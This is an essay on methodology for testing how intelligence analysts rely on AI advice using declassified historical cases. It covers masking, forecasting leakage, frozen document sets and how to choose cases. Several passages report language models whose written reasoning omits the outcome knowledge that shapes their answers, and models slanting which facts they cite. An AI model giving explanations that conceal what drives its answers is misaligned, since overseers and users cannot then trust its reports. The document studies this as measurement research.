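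How specialist knowledge of a country affects scores depends on the case. In what Davis called the "paradox of expertise", such knowledge usually leads specialists to the right answer, because most situations carry on as before, but it also makes them slow to accept signs of exceptional change. One senior analyst who had misjudged the events of 1989 saw a "nearly perfect correlation" between colleagues' expertise and how long they took to notice what was happening in Eastern Europe. On 9 November 1989, the day the Berlin Wall opened, CIA experts were explaining to President Bush why it was not likely to fall soon.

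If Davis is right, masking a famous surprise removes the beliefs that misled the original analysts. Participants may then do better than real specialists would have, and a researcher could wrongly credit the aid. On a case where nothing happened, masking would make analysts look worse than they are. Davis warned that anecdotes are no substitute for controlled experiments. His own anecdotes come largely from people explaining their mistakes, so hindsight may have distorted them too.

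Masking should also make people rely more on the aid, since they have less knowledge of their own to check it against. One of Davis's stories from 1973 shows how this can happen with human advisers. The chairman of the American committee that issued warnings was worried about war, and in two successive weeks he called in the CIA's Middle East experts to tell them so. Both times he deferred to their judgement that war was unlikely. He covered the whole world and had only recently begun reading about the region in any detail, whereas they had followed it for years. A participant with a masked file is in much the same position. If that participant defers to the aid, the result may fairly reflect how a generalist behaves but be a poor guide to how a specialist would.

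Researchers could measure this loss by giving masked and unmasked versions of an unfamiliar case to analysts who know the region. Instructors sometimes invent a whole country, which frees students from historical precedent. Nobody can recognise such a case, but its author decides how it ends, which removes the main reason for using history.

### Obscure cases

A test designer can keep the real names and geography in an obscure case because participants are unlikely to recognise it. Fischhoff's choice of the Gurkha war worked because readers who were not told the outcome did not already know it. Many cases are obscure because an alarm passed and nothing happened. A reliance test needs such cases, and a set of famous ones contains too few.

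Little-known cases tend to be less well documented. Governments investigate and argue over their disasters and declassify the records, which historians then study. A border scare that came to nothing may have left one finished report and no raw evidence. Its outcome can also be less certain, because nobody investigated whether the troops ever had orders to attack.

How obscure a case is also depends on the reader. A case is left unmasked so that specialists can use what they know, but they are also the people most likely to have heard of it. The *Iowa* explosion would be new to most students today, but it is a bad choice for working analysts, many of whom know it from training. A short pilot with people from the same office as the intended participants would be a better guide to how familiar a case is than the test builder's guess.

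### Skip buttons and questions at the end

Pastcasting means forecasting a question that has already been resolved, using only information from before its resolution. One public website lets users practise on old questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, each set at a date before the answer was known. To guard against temporal leakage, in which forecasters see information from after that date, the site has a search tool that excludes later results. The tool can also fetch archived copies of web pages, since the live versions may have changed. Users can skip any question whose answer they already know, and the designers planned to show widely known questions less often.

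The button is easy to add and leaves the case intact, but it depends on participants being honest, as the site's creators acknowledged. It also depends on participants recognising what they already know. One early user often remembered that an event had happened but not that it had happened after the question's deadline, and so gave the wrong answer with some confidence. Another user found that the descriptions of two of the 30 questions they looked at gave away the resolution.

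Dishonesty pays best on surprises. The site compares each user with the crowd that forecast the question at the time, and for the outcome that occurred the score is in essence

$$\ln\left(\frac{\text{user's probability}}{\text{crowd's probability}}\right)$$

A user who knows the answer and says 99 per cent gains about 0.04 if the crowd gave the event 95 per cent, but 1.6, nearly forty times as much, if the crowd gave it 20 per cent. Most historical intelligence cases are of the second kind. However, the crowd's forecast is still a useful benchmark, because people made it before the event and hindsight cannot affect it. For the 1962 and 1973 cases, the closest equivalent is the analysts' estimates, which they gave in words.

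A skip button for familiar cases suits a site with many short questions better than an experiment with a few long files. Participants may recognise a case only after an hour's reading, and skipping it then wastes the session. Offering the button at the start also encourages them to try to work out which case it is.

Asking participants at the end whether they recognised the case avoids inviting them to look for a real event as they work. It takes a few minutes and leaves the material unchanged, but it detects recognition without preventing it. The Hermanns' experience suggests starting with an open question: "Did this remind you of any real event, and if so, which?" A list of events, including several false candidates, can follow to catch people who partly recognised the case. Participants should also mark where in the file the thought occurred to them, and they should not talk to one another,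 or to messengers who might discuss the case, before answering.

Researchers have to check whether participants recognise the case before anyone reveals it. Fischhoff and Beyth's participants remembered having expected what they later believed had happened, and people who have just learned that they were reading about 1973 may likewise feel that they had suspected it all along. It also helps to ask separately how participants think the story ended and how sure they are, because someone who can't name the war or the countries may still remember that the exercise turned out to be real, which is enough to change their score.

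## Language models that already know the outcome

An analyst who recognises a rebuilt case can skip it or admit afterwards to having known the outcome, but a language model offers no such check. Its training text almost certainly included histories of the Cuban missile crisis, the Yom Kippur War and the search for Iraq's weapons. If a researcher gives it the file for 19 September 1962 and it advises that Soviet missiles are on their way, that advice may come from the evidence in the file or from the histories in its training text. GPT's reading of the disguised Yom Kippur War case had the same weakness.

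### Right advice for the wrong reason

An aid might get 19 of 20 famous cases right because it remembers them, but only 14 of 20 live questions right. Its score on the old cases would then be a poor measure of how useful it is to an intelligence desk.

The test of reliance is also weaker, because when only one piece of advice in 20 is wrong, at most one trial can show whether an analyst resists bad advice. An analyst who assumes the model has read about the crisis would be sensible to copy every answer, and the test would record this as excellent use of good advice. On live questions, the same habit would mean accepting six wrong answers in 20.

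Remembering the outcome may also improve the aid's explanations. A model whose training data included the outcome can pick out the two reports that mattered from a hundred and confidently dismiss the rest. Participants could then learn to trust a skill at sorting evidence that the same model lacks when the outcome is unknown.

### Telling a model to forget

The easiest fix is to tell the model to answer as if today were 19 September 1962. Researchers call this simulated ignorance. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it on nine models with about 470 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. About 200 had resolved before training ended for any of the models, so every model had probably read the answers. The rest had resolved after the last model's training ended, so none had. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before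 1 January 2023. If the instruction worked, the models would do about equally well on both groups.

The instruction removed only 48 per cent of the models' advantage on the questions they had read about. This was measured by the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, on which 0 is perfect and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. The instruction removed 91 per cent of the advantage on business questions, but only 33 per cent on politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suspect that heavy news coverage fixes an event more firmly in a model. If so, an event as heavily covered as the Cuban missile crisis is an especially poor choice of test case.

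Asking the models to write out their reasoning did not solve the problem. More than 98 per cent of the explanations made no reference to anything after the permitted date, yet the advantage remained, and it was larger in the three models built for extended reasoning. One question asked whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by the start of 2024, which they did not. Gemini 2.5 Pro's explanation gave a chance of 10 to 20 per cent based on past conflicts, but its final answer was 4 per cent. The drop from 10 to 4 may have come from ordinary judgement or from memory of the outcome, and even a careful analyst could not have told which from the explanation.

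The two groups of questions seem to have been equally hard, since human forecasters on Metaculus scored 0.232 on the older group and 0.243 on the newer one. Another check used questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fell inside DeepSeek-V3.2's training period but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek scored 0.136 on these and GPT scored 0.204, although the two were roughly level on questions from after both training periods.

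There is still a reason to doubt the exact size of the gap. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, scored five leading models only on questions that had resolved after their training ended, where remembering an outcome was impossible. Four of the five still did better on the older half of the questions, by up to 0.061 on the Brier scale. A model has read more about the world just before its training ended, which honestly helps with questions from soon afterwards. The advantage that survived the instruction in the nine-model study was not much bigger, at 0.064 for ordinary models and 0.086 for reasoning models. (Elsewhere the same study puts it at about 0.13, so "roughly half" is a safer summary than 52 per cent.)

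This dispute hardly matters for a Cold War case. The aid may not have any information from after the cutoff date, and even the fact that there was a famous crisis over Cuba is far too much.

### A faint memory is enough

Zhang and Stadie also worked out how much a partial memory is worth. In their model, the memory pulls an honest forecast some fraction *w* of the way towards the true outcome:

$$\text{forecast given} = (1-w)\times\text{honest forecast} + w\times\text{outcome}$$

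The distance from the truth shrinks by the factor 1 − *w*, so the squared error shrinks by the square of that. The share of the error that disappears is

$$1-(1-w)^2 = w(2-w)$$

The CIA's replay produced a forecast of 25 per cent for missiles in Cuba. If a language model would give the same forecast without knowing the outcome, but its memory of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to the truth, the result is 62.5 per cent and the squared error falls by three quarters. The advice also changes from "probably not" to "probably". Moving the forecast only 30 per cent of the way to the truth still reduces the squared error by 51 per cent.

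Remembering the outcome improves a model's score more when the outcome was surprising. If a forecast made without that knowledge gave a 5 per cent chance to an attack that never came, its squared error was only 0.0025, so perfect recall could reduce it by no more than that. Leakage therefore inflates scores most on outcomes that surprised people and that writers then covered at length. Most of the cases an intelligence researcher would think of first are of this kind.

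The formula assumes that remembering a case biases a model towards the correct answer. A model that had memorized pre-1992 accounts of Cuba would be biased towards the wrong answer about short-range nuclear weapons.

Zhang and Stadie propose two ways to estimate the inflation and subtract it. One looks for a sudden jump in error at the date a model's training ended, since skill should change gradually across that date while memory of outcomes stops. The other compares the model with a similar one whose training ended earlier. Both methods detected leakage that the researchers had planted in specially trained twin models. Among commercial models, they found one clear sign of leakage at a training boundary, and no significant leakage at the boundaries they tested in five models that had looked suspicious on a simple before-and-after comparison. Neither method can correct a test on 1962, because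 the nearest training boundary of a modern commercial model is some sixty years away, and the comparison would need a similar model trained on nothing written after September 1962.

### Leaks through the question and the search

An aid with no memory of a case can still deduce the answer from how the test was set. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 2021 question asking whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100. A forecaster who knows that the question is being scored in 2025 can deduce that the answer is no, because nobody could have confirmed a yes before 2026. A forecaster could deduce the answers to at least 3.8 per cent of the questions in one published collection this way, and at least 10 per cent in another.

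Questions written after the event are worse because news reports mostly cover things that happened, so questions drawn from them tend to be oddly specific. One was whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. On one set of such questions, even simple classifiers got more than 80 per cent right.

The question "Will there be Soviet medium- or intermediate-range missiles in Cuba on 15 October?" slightly gives away the answer, because someone who didn't know the outcome would have little reason to single out those weapons and that day. The September estimate also considered other weapons and a submarine base, and a test builder who asks about all of them reveals less.

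Aids that search the web bring in another leak. Google can limit results to pages from before a given date, but Paleka and colleagues found that a search for "jan 6" limited to before 2020 returned pages about American politics, an association that dates from the Capitol riot of 2021. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, checked how common such failures are. They ran searches for 393 resolved questions on Google and 389 on DuckDuckGo, with each filter set to the day the question opened:

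| Share of questions with at least one page that | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| gave major information from after the cutoff | 71% | 81% |
| revealed the answer | 41% | 55% |

For a 2021 question about North Korean missile launches, the filter let through a database that was first published in 2017 but that its owners updated until 2023. It also let through a 2016 article whose text contained no later information but whose sidebar mentioned a launch in December 2023.

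El Lahib and colleagues tested a model on 93 questions. It scored 0.242 with only clean pages, about the same as with no pages, and 0.108 with pages that leaked the answer. The difference between these scores overstates the typical effect of leaks, since the researchers chose questions for which at least one page gave the answer away. The same model both judged the pages for leaks and made the forecasts.

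Leakage was higher for older cutoffs, at about 46 per cent of the pages on Google for 2021 and 2022, against 27 per cent for 2025. A date filter cannot work for 1962 because there were no web pages then, so an aid working on a Cold War file should have no access to the web.

### Changing the names

Masking is meant to stop a model from connecting the file with what it has read. *SocietyBench* (2026), a test of how well models forecast social events, went further than most. It replaced the names and moved every date by the same amount, which preserves the intervals between events. A panel of other models then tried to name the real event and its period. If any of them could, *SocietyBench* altered the text and repeated the check, for up to five rounds, and dropped events that the panel still recognised.

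Anyone masking a Cold War case should use that panel, and should expect it to show that the masking fails. For example, a masked case might describe a distant power shipping anti-aircraft missiles and technicians to a revolutionary island just off its rival's coast. A current model would very probably still name the case, and disguising the island and the weapons too would leave little of it.

Passing the panel does not prove ignorance either. *SocietyBench* accepts an event if the panel can name only its general class. A model that recognises "secret arms build-up discovered late" could be biased towards alarm without identifying the case as Cuba, just as the models in the ignorance study could use information they never mentioned.

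Masking also takes evidence away from a model, as it does from human participants. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) deals with this problem in finance, where researchers hide company names so that a model can't use memorized share performance. Names and figures in financial texts sometimes help a reader interpret them, so removing these details loses information. In the Cuban file, the earlier Soviet deliveries of SA-2s are reassuring only to a reader who knows which countries received them and that no strategic missiles followed.

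### Freezing the documents

Bench to the Future, a series of pastcasting tests from the forecasting company FutureSearch, replaces the live web with a saved copy. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes the second edition, which has 1,417 questions from October 2025 and an average of about 10,000 saved pages for each. Models can search only those pages. The third edition has 1,907 questions, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design with old Reddit posts. It scores each forecast against the outcome and against the betting-market price at the time, which is a human forecast made without hindsight.

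A rebuilt intelligence case already uses a frozen collection of documents, so freezing them takes no extra work. But this doesn't prevent a model from using what it learned in training. Liptay and colleagues noticed that Claude Opus 4.7, whose training ran to January 2026, appeared to use knowledge from after October 2025, even though the documents it was given ended that month.

Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *OracleProto*, therefore add an admission rule. A model may attempt a question only if

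$$\text{end of training} \le \text{forecast date} < \text{date the answer became known}$$

They also filter the search results, and an audit found that only 1.37 per cent of what remained was leaked. Under this rule, an aid for the September estimate must have finished its training by 19 September 1962, which rules out every commercial model.

Liptay and colleagues ran one agent eight times on each of 200 hard questions, with the same frozen collection of documents available each time. On 38 per cent of the questions, some runs ended with a probability above 50 per cent and others with one below it. If each participant in a reliance test gets a fresh answer from the aid, some will therefore receive right advice and others wrong advice on the same case. Saving one answer and showing it to everyone avoids this.

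### Dating every claim

Another repair checks the aid's reasoning one claim at a time. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, break an explanation into separate claims and look up when each one became public. They then rerun the model with different combinations of the claims to see how much each moves the forecast. That gives every claim a weight, and the leakage score is

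$$\frac{\text{weight of claims from after the cutoff}}{\text{weight of all claims}}$$

If a forecast rests on three claims with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the first relies on information from after the cutoff date, half of the reasoning is contaminated. A leaked detail that doesn't affect the forecast has a weight of zero.

Their system, TimeSPEC, discards the late claims, searches for replacements and writes the final forecast from the claims that pass. On 1,942 older questions, it cut the leaked share from 4.7–13.1 per cent, depending on the model, to 0.8–1.8 per cent. Accuracy fell by at most 1.5 percentage points.

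Checking for leaks by publication date gives wrong results on secret evidence. Analysts in 1962 knew that the CIA's 211 earlier reports of missile activity in Cuba had all been wrong, but the public could not have known this until the government released the records. A check by publication date would therefore reject this fact as a leak of later information. For a rebuilt case, the check should test whether a claim rests on a document in the evidence file.

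A model's knowledge of the outcome can bias its argument even when it uses only facts permitted by their dates. If its training data revealed that the missiles were there, it could mention that the shipments were arriving unusually fast and that Soviet crews were probably manning the new sites, but omit the 211 false alarms. Every claim would pass a date check, but hindsight would have influenced which ones it included, as it does when a person who knows the outcome picks the documents.

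### Advice written in advance

The surest way to keep a model's memory of the outcome out of the advice is to have the experimenter, rather than a model, write it. Half of the participants might read that the chance of missiles is 25 per cent and the other half that it is 75 per cent, with explanations of the same length and tone.

A writer who knows about the missiles will probably argue better for 75 per cent than for 25. Someone who has never heard of the case could write both versions instead, and other people unfamiliar with it could rate how persuasive each version is before the experiment starts. A language model could also draft them if the experimenter assigned the conclusions. The model's memory of the case would then not affect which side it argued for, but it might still make the argument for the true side more convincing.

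The archives also hold advice that people wrote before anyone knew the outcome. The September estimate was wrong about Cuba, while McCone's cables reached the right conclusion from a doubtful premise. On Iraq's aluminium tubes, the CIA and the Department of Energy gave opposite advice from much the same evidence. An experimenter could put these documents into a common format and present them as an aid's output. They contain no information from after the cutoff, and their mistakes are ones that competent people made.

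Scripted advice can't show how accurate any actual tool is, or how analysts respond to the mistakes such tools make. Knowing about those mistakes would make the scripts more realistic. Liptay and colleagues had expert forecasters examine 130 of an agent's worst forecasts, and the experts found serious errors of strategic reasoning in 24. Many came from misjudging leaders' incentives or whether they would carry out their threats. In one case the agent gave a 72 per cent chance of a long strike by Nigerian university lecturers, largely because their president had said the next stage would be "total". He was bargaining, and the strike never happened. A script for May 1973 could have the aid take Sadat's threats at face value in the same way. Participants would have a fair chance to object, since the file would show that he had made such threats before.

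### Models that stop in 1913 or 1930

A few groups have trained models only on old text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model with 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, trained on English text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which is about half that size and was trained on text that ends a year before the First World War.

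These models can hold a conversation and follow simple instructions. Given a few examples, talkie can write a one-line computer program, although its training text predates the digital computer. Levine and colleagues also trained a matching model on modern web text. Talkie came close to that model on basic language and number tasks but did worse overall, partly because scanning software garbles old print.

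Language models trained only on old text would make poor intelligence aids for now. On a set of difficult school science questions, mostly with four choices, TypewriterLM got 28 per cent right and talkie 36, against 52 for a small modern model. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 866 questions about the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930. The old-text models were best at recognising an authentic answer as likely, but commercial models wrote much better answers, and an analyst needs an aid that can write an assessment. TypewriterLM can also take in only about 8,000 tokens, or word fragments, at a time, which is too few for a hundred-page evidence file.

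Luo and colleagues measured how well the models keep to their dates by asking about 1,744 historical events from 1700 onwards:

| Share of events correctly described and dated | Before the model's cutoff | After it |
|---|---|---|
| talkie, conversational version | 34.5% | 0.0% |
| TypewriterLM, best version | 6.2% | 0.1% |

A looser standard, which ignored the date, put the leaks at 0.9 and 0.6 per cent. These low rates are weak evidence that little leaked, because a model that can recall only 6 per cent of what it should would also reveal very little later knowledge. Some later facts definitely leaked into both models. TypewriterLM's included the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, because the library data gave some long-running publications the date of their first volume. Talkie's included some details of the Second World War and the division of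 Germany. Talkie's makers also used modern Claude models to train it in conversation, which they acknowledge makes its behaviour more modern.

Both dates are too early for the Cold War. The Soviet Union didn't exist in 1913, and Israel, the CIA and nuclear weapons didn't exist in 1930. The builder would have to put thirty or forty years of history in the file and hope that the model could reason about Khrushchev from a summary. A group of models called Ranke-4B has cutoffs between 1913 and 1946, which is still too early. Luo and colleagues mention another family with cutoffs from 1900 to 1963, and a model from it with a cutoff just before September 1962 would have the right date. But those models have only 110 million parameters, and they are a type that fills in missing words and can't write an assessment.

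Levine and colleagues stopped at 1930 because American copyright on older works has expired. Under the same rule, books from 1961 whose publishers renewed the copyright will enter the public domain in 2057.

The Iraq case is more promising. Finance researchers have built models with yearly cutoffs from 2000 to 2024, the largest with 4 billion parameters. A model with a cutoff at the end of 2001 could be tested on the October 2002 file, because its training data would not include the fact that the searchers later found nothing. It is unclear whether a model this small could produce a useful analysis of the aluminium tubes.

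### A crisis newer than the model

The remaining option is to keep the modern model and change the case. In March 2026 Li and colleagues (not the team that tested simulated ignorance) tested five models on the war between Iran, Israel and the United States, which had begun a few days earlier, after the models' training had ended. At each of 11 points in time from 27 February to 6 March, they gave the models news published before then by 12 outlets and asked for probabilities on three to five questions, 42 in all. The pool of articles grew from 158 at the first point to 1,787 at the last.

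The models averaged 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect and always answering 50 per cent earns 0.5. They did better on economic effects (0.79) than on escalation or political signals (0.67). The researchers warn against treating the study as a benchmark. They gave each event at least a week to happen, and a different period could change some of the answers.

The first point in time, the day before the American and Israeli strikes, is the most useful for a reliance test because the models produced both better and worse advice from the same file, without a script and without the outcome in their training data. Asked whether the United States might put sanctions or diplomacy ahead of force, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave weight to reports of progress at talks in Geneva. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the diplomatic path much less likely, on the grounds that the military build-up had created its own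 momentum.

The builders' hindsight still affects the questions. They chose the 11 moments partly by asking five people in the region what they remembered most vividly, and based the questions on those moments.

The bigger obstacle is that analysts read the news, and by the second week of March any participant knew that the strikes had taken place. A clean test would have had to collect their answers before the strikes, making it a live test with a short wait for the outcome. A later study could use a recent episode that few people noticed. Either way, the models' saved answers remain useful, because a researcher can show participants what a model wrote on 27 February instead of asking a newer model whose training data covers the war.

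The chance to run the models afresh does not last because, as Ye and colleagues point out, each new model learns from text closer to the present. An outcome that was unknown last year is in this year's training data. The official end dates of training are also not fully reliable. GPT-4o's was October 2023, and it responded that it had no information about any meeting that year between Presidents Biden and Xi. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its knowledge ran to November, it described their meeting of 15 November. This may have been a guess, since the press had already discussed a possible visit. A model's release date is a safer limit, provided that nobody has updated its instructions since.

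A crisis this recent also comes without its secret record. The models in March 2026 were given news reports. A file for October 1973 built the same way would leave out Marwan's warning and the intercepted news that Soviet families were leaving Syria. Participants would be doing a different job from an intelligence analyst's, and a panel could say only what the public evidence supported. There are no released estimates to compare them with and no inquiry findings to dispute. Some answers will change, as the count of Soviet warheads in Cuba did after thirty years. News reports can establish that the strikes came on 28 February, but whether Washington still took the Geneva talks seriously the day before can be settled only with documents that are probably still classified. By the time a government releases them, every model in use will have been trained on accounts of how the war ended.

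## Choosing a set of cases and scoring reliance on them

Researchers seem to have run only a few tests of how soldiers and intelligence staff respond to machine advice, mostly on short tasks such as identifying aircraft or counting cars. No published study appears to have used a declassified intelligence case to measure analysts' reliance on an aid, though a classified or little-known one may exist. Zlotnick came close by running a formula on the Cuban evidence, but no analyst had to decide whether to follow its odds. The *Iowa* experiments had participants and a historical case, but they tested a way of organising participants' own ratings. Anyone running such a test has to borrow methods from experiments on other tasks.

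### Cadets and aircraft

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. Of the 529 cadets invited, 236 took part for a small amount of course credit. They had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten timed rounds. In most of these, a "team member" offered an identification after the cadet had answered, and the cadet could keep or change the first answer. The instructions described this adviser as either an algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

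For comparison, the researchers used 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. All were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The main results come from the easier rounds in which the adviser was an algorithm. Cadets switched to wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of these trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. Both figures are low partly because they include trials with right advice, where nobody could make this mistake. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that the rates in trials with wrong advice were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

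Kahn and colleagues also report "algorithm aversion", the rejection of correct advice, in about 45 per cent of trials for both groups. This is weak evidence of aversion because they counted everyone who did not switch, apparently including people whose first answer was correct and matched the advice. With no trials excluded, five easier rounds for each of 236 cadets, with an algorithm in four of the nine experimental conditions, would produce about 524 trials, close to the published total of 516. Roughly half of those trials had correct advice. If the cadets' first answers were as accurate as in practice, when they got 77 per cent right, about 200 of the 229 supposed rejections came from cadets who had no reason to switch.

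The published totals therefore can't be used to calculate the two standard reliance measures, which count only trials where the person and the aid disagreed. The totals do show that wrong advice misled cadets less often than it misled the public.

Cadets also switched more often when the adviser had supposedly been tested thoroughly (8.5 per cent) than when it had not (4.6 per cent), while the public barely distinguished the two. Kahn and colleagues see this as good calibration. It was a sensible response to the description, but the advice was no more accurate in one condition than in the other. (The paper gives the cadets' overall switching rate as 6.5 per cent in the text and 14 per cent in a table, so the levels need some caution.)

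Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the results suggest training against automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on machines, could be effective. That is possible, but the training was not randomly assigned. The cadets were also much better at the task than the public, who got 52 per cent right in practice, about what guessing would achieve. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, so the difference in skill could also explain the results. Practice accuracy did not predict mistakes in the researchers' model, which counts somewhat against this explanation. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training made the difference.

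### Tests on intelligence staff

Hood (2023), in *The Devil You Don't Know*, recruited 75 analysts with a background in satellite imagery, of whom 47 finished. They counted four-door cars in four blurry images with the help of a supposed AI, whose counts were random numbers scattered around the right answer. Some analysts saw a single recommended count. Those who instead saw the output of six models, with statistics for choosing among them, counted more accurately.

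People who saw the single number reported relying on it more, but their answers were no closer to it. The same mismatch appeared more clearly when 124 business analysts and editors counted errors in written passages. This supports measuring reliance by what people do rather than what they report. But Hood's measure was the distance between the final answer and the advice, with no first answer for comparison, so someone who ignored the AI and counted well could look reliant.

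An older experiment came much closer to the judgements that warning analysts make. In *Empirical Evaluation of a Decision-Analytic Aid*, Christen and Samet (1980) wrote scenarios for two political-military crises, one in a familiar setting and one in an unfamiliar one. Each crisis had two versions, one where the enemy intended to attack and one where it did not. In a preliminary study with other participants, they checked that the evidence pointed the intended way. Twenty-four experienced naval intelligence analysts then worked on the attack version of one crisis and the no-attack version of the other. They read five intelligence summaries, and after each one they judged the enemy's intentions and recommended one of four courses of action. Half the analysts used a computer program that combined probabilities with the costs and benefits of each action.

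The program led to more correct decisions in the attack versions but not in the quiet ones. It recommended 33 per cent more correct decisions than its users made, which suggests that they relied on it too little. Christen and Samet concluded that designers need to build users' confidence in such aids. But a count of correct decisions does not show how often users were right to overrule the program, and greater confidence might have led them to accept its mistakes too.

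Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, gave 29 German soldiers 50 press articles, some of them irrelevant, about the April 2017 poison gas attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun. The soldiers had 30 minutes to answer factual questions and then rate how likely various statements were. Fourteen had an AI search tool, automatic summaries and labels for names and places. Overall, their answers were closer to those of seven experienced analysts, who had worked without the AI or a time limit, than the other soldiers' answers were.

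A rebuilt intelligence case could use much the same format, but this experiment did not measure reliance. Two trick questions came close. One asked which other nations had joined the American air strike that followed, and the answer was none. The other asked what signs there were of a conventional explosion without a release of gas, and the accepted answer was "nothing". The AI search got both wrong because it always found some passage that seemed to fit. Recording how many soldiers copied its wrong answers would have directly tested over-reliance.

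Working analysts are hard to recruit but worth the effort, because results from online workers could make analysts look more gullible than they are. Online workers earn more by finishing quickly and have little reason to check a recommendation. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) identified four studies that found no automation bias, and all four had tested experts on tasks that matched their work. Several of the studies that did find it had used online workers.

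### Why famous cases reward alarm

The best-known cases are mostly missed warnings. Suppose a researcher collects ten famous cases, nine of which ended in an attack or a secret deployment. A program that prints "attack likely" without reading the file is right in nine of them. An analyst who always follows its advice corrects every wrong first answer in those nine cases and gets a perfect score for accepting good advice. Only the tenth case, where the program is wrong, can show that this analyst can't recognise bad advice.

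Iraq in 2002 is a useful false alarm to include, but it is so famous that many participants will recognise it. The set also needs crises that passed without war, such as the spring 1973 alert, and estimates that proved right.

Another declassified candidate is a war scare from the Sino-Soviet border dispute. *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute*, an article by Fisk that the CIA released in 1994, compares two methods of intelligence warning on a question from August 1969, whether the Soviet Union would try to destroy China's young nuclear programme within the next month. The Soviet Union made no such attempt. The question specifies an event and a deadline, and it dates from the crisis, so nobody has to invent one with hindsight.

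A participant who knows nothing about 1969 can still answer no without opening the file, by reasoning that a Soviet attack on Chinese nuclear sites would be well known. Many crises that passed quietly share this weakness. Smaller events are safer because few people could say from general knowledge whether a particular army crossed a particular border in a given month.

Correct estimates are harder to find than failures because they rarely lead to an inquiry. The cases already described include a few, such as the October 2002 judgement on the range of Iraq's missiles and the May 1973 estimate. A more systematic method is to take all the warnings and estimates that one office produced over several years and keep those with a clear question and a known outcome. As Zlotnick pointed out, surprises are rare, so a random sample might contain none. The researcher could include every surprise and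 a random selection of the rest, and publish how many of each were available.

The aid also has to make both kinds of mistake. In a set of eight cases, it could rightly warn in two, rightly reassure in two, wrongly warn in two and wrongly reassure in two. Someone who always expects the worst will then be right only half the time. For example, if Christen and Samet had used only the attack versions, they could have reported that the program simply improved decisions.

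A balanced set has a drawback of its own, because real crises do not end in war half the time. Suppose an aid gives a warning in 80 per cent of crises that lead to an attack and 20 per cent of those that do not. In a set with equal numbers of each, 80 per cent of its warnings are right. If only one real crisis in ten leads to an attack, the share falls to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2} \approx 0.31$$

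An analyst who learned in the test to follow the aid's warnings would follow far too many at work. Researchers should therefore report reliance on warnings separately from reliance on reassurance, and tell participants how common attacks are in the set. Otherwise an analyst will lose marks for sensibly assuming that most crises pass without an attack, as they usually do outside the test.

### Why more analysts cannot replace more cases

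A test with eight cases and 4,000 analysts would measure very precisely how people respond to those eight cases. But an intelligence agency wants to know how its analysts will use the aid on the next case, and that depends on how much reliance varies between cases. Wrong advice may be easy to spot in one file, where it contradicts a photograph, and almost impossible in another.

A simple formula shows the limit. Let *p* be the average rate at which analysts switch to right advice, *s* the amount by which the true rate typically varies between cases, *K* the number of cases and *n* the number of trials. Leaving aside differences between analysts, the uncertainty in the measured rate is roughly

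$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{s^2}{K} + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Adding analysts reduces only the second term. Suppose the average rate is 60 per cent and typically varies by 20 percentage points between cases. Four cases with 80 relevant trials then give a standard error of about 11 points. Using a hundred times as many analysts would reduce it only to 10, while doubling the number of cases with the same number of analysts would reduce it to 8.

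Under the same assumption, a margin of error of about 10 points either way requires at least 16 cases with right advice, however many analysts take part. Wrong advice requires another 16, unless the researcher scripts the advice so that half the analysts get right advice on each case and half get wrong advice. These numbers are only a guide, because nobody seems to have measured how much reliance varies between intelligence cases. If it varied half as much, four cases of each kind would be enough.

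Even 16 is a lot for this subject. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, notes that important national security events are rare enough to make statistical evaluation difficult, and that the most important judgements are often classified. It is tempting to get more cases by asking several questions about each file, as with the five questions about Iraq's weapons. But an analyst who distrusts the aid on the aluminium tubes may also distrust it on the mobile factories. If the results of such questions have a correlation of 0.5, five of them provide about as much information as

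$$\frac{5}{1 + 4 \times 0.5} \approx 1.7$$

unrelated questions. Using two cutoff dates for the same crisis creates the same problem.

Each analyst needs to work through only some of the cases. In the medical experiment reported in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 skin-disease questions from a pool of 320. If forty intelligence analysts each took eight cases from a pool of 32, they would complete 320 trials, the same number as if they had all taken the same eight. In the example above, with 80 relevant trials, the larger pool would reduce the standard error from 11 points to about 7, but it would require building 24 more evidence files.

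The margins of error in the medical study reflect differences between physicians but not between questions. This matters less with 320 questions than it would with eight. With only eight cases, margins based only on participants would be too narrow, and an agency could learn little from them about the next crisis.

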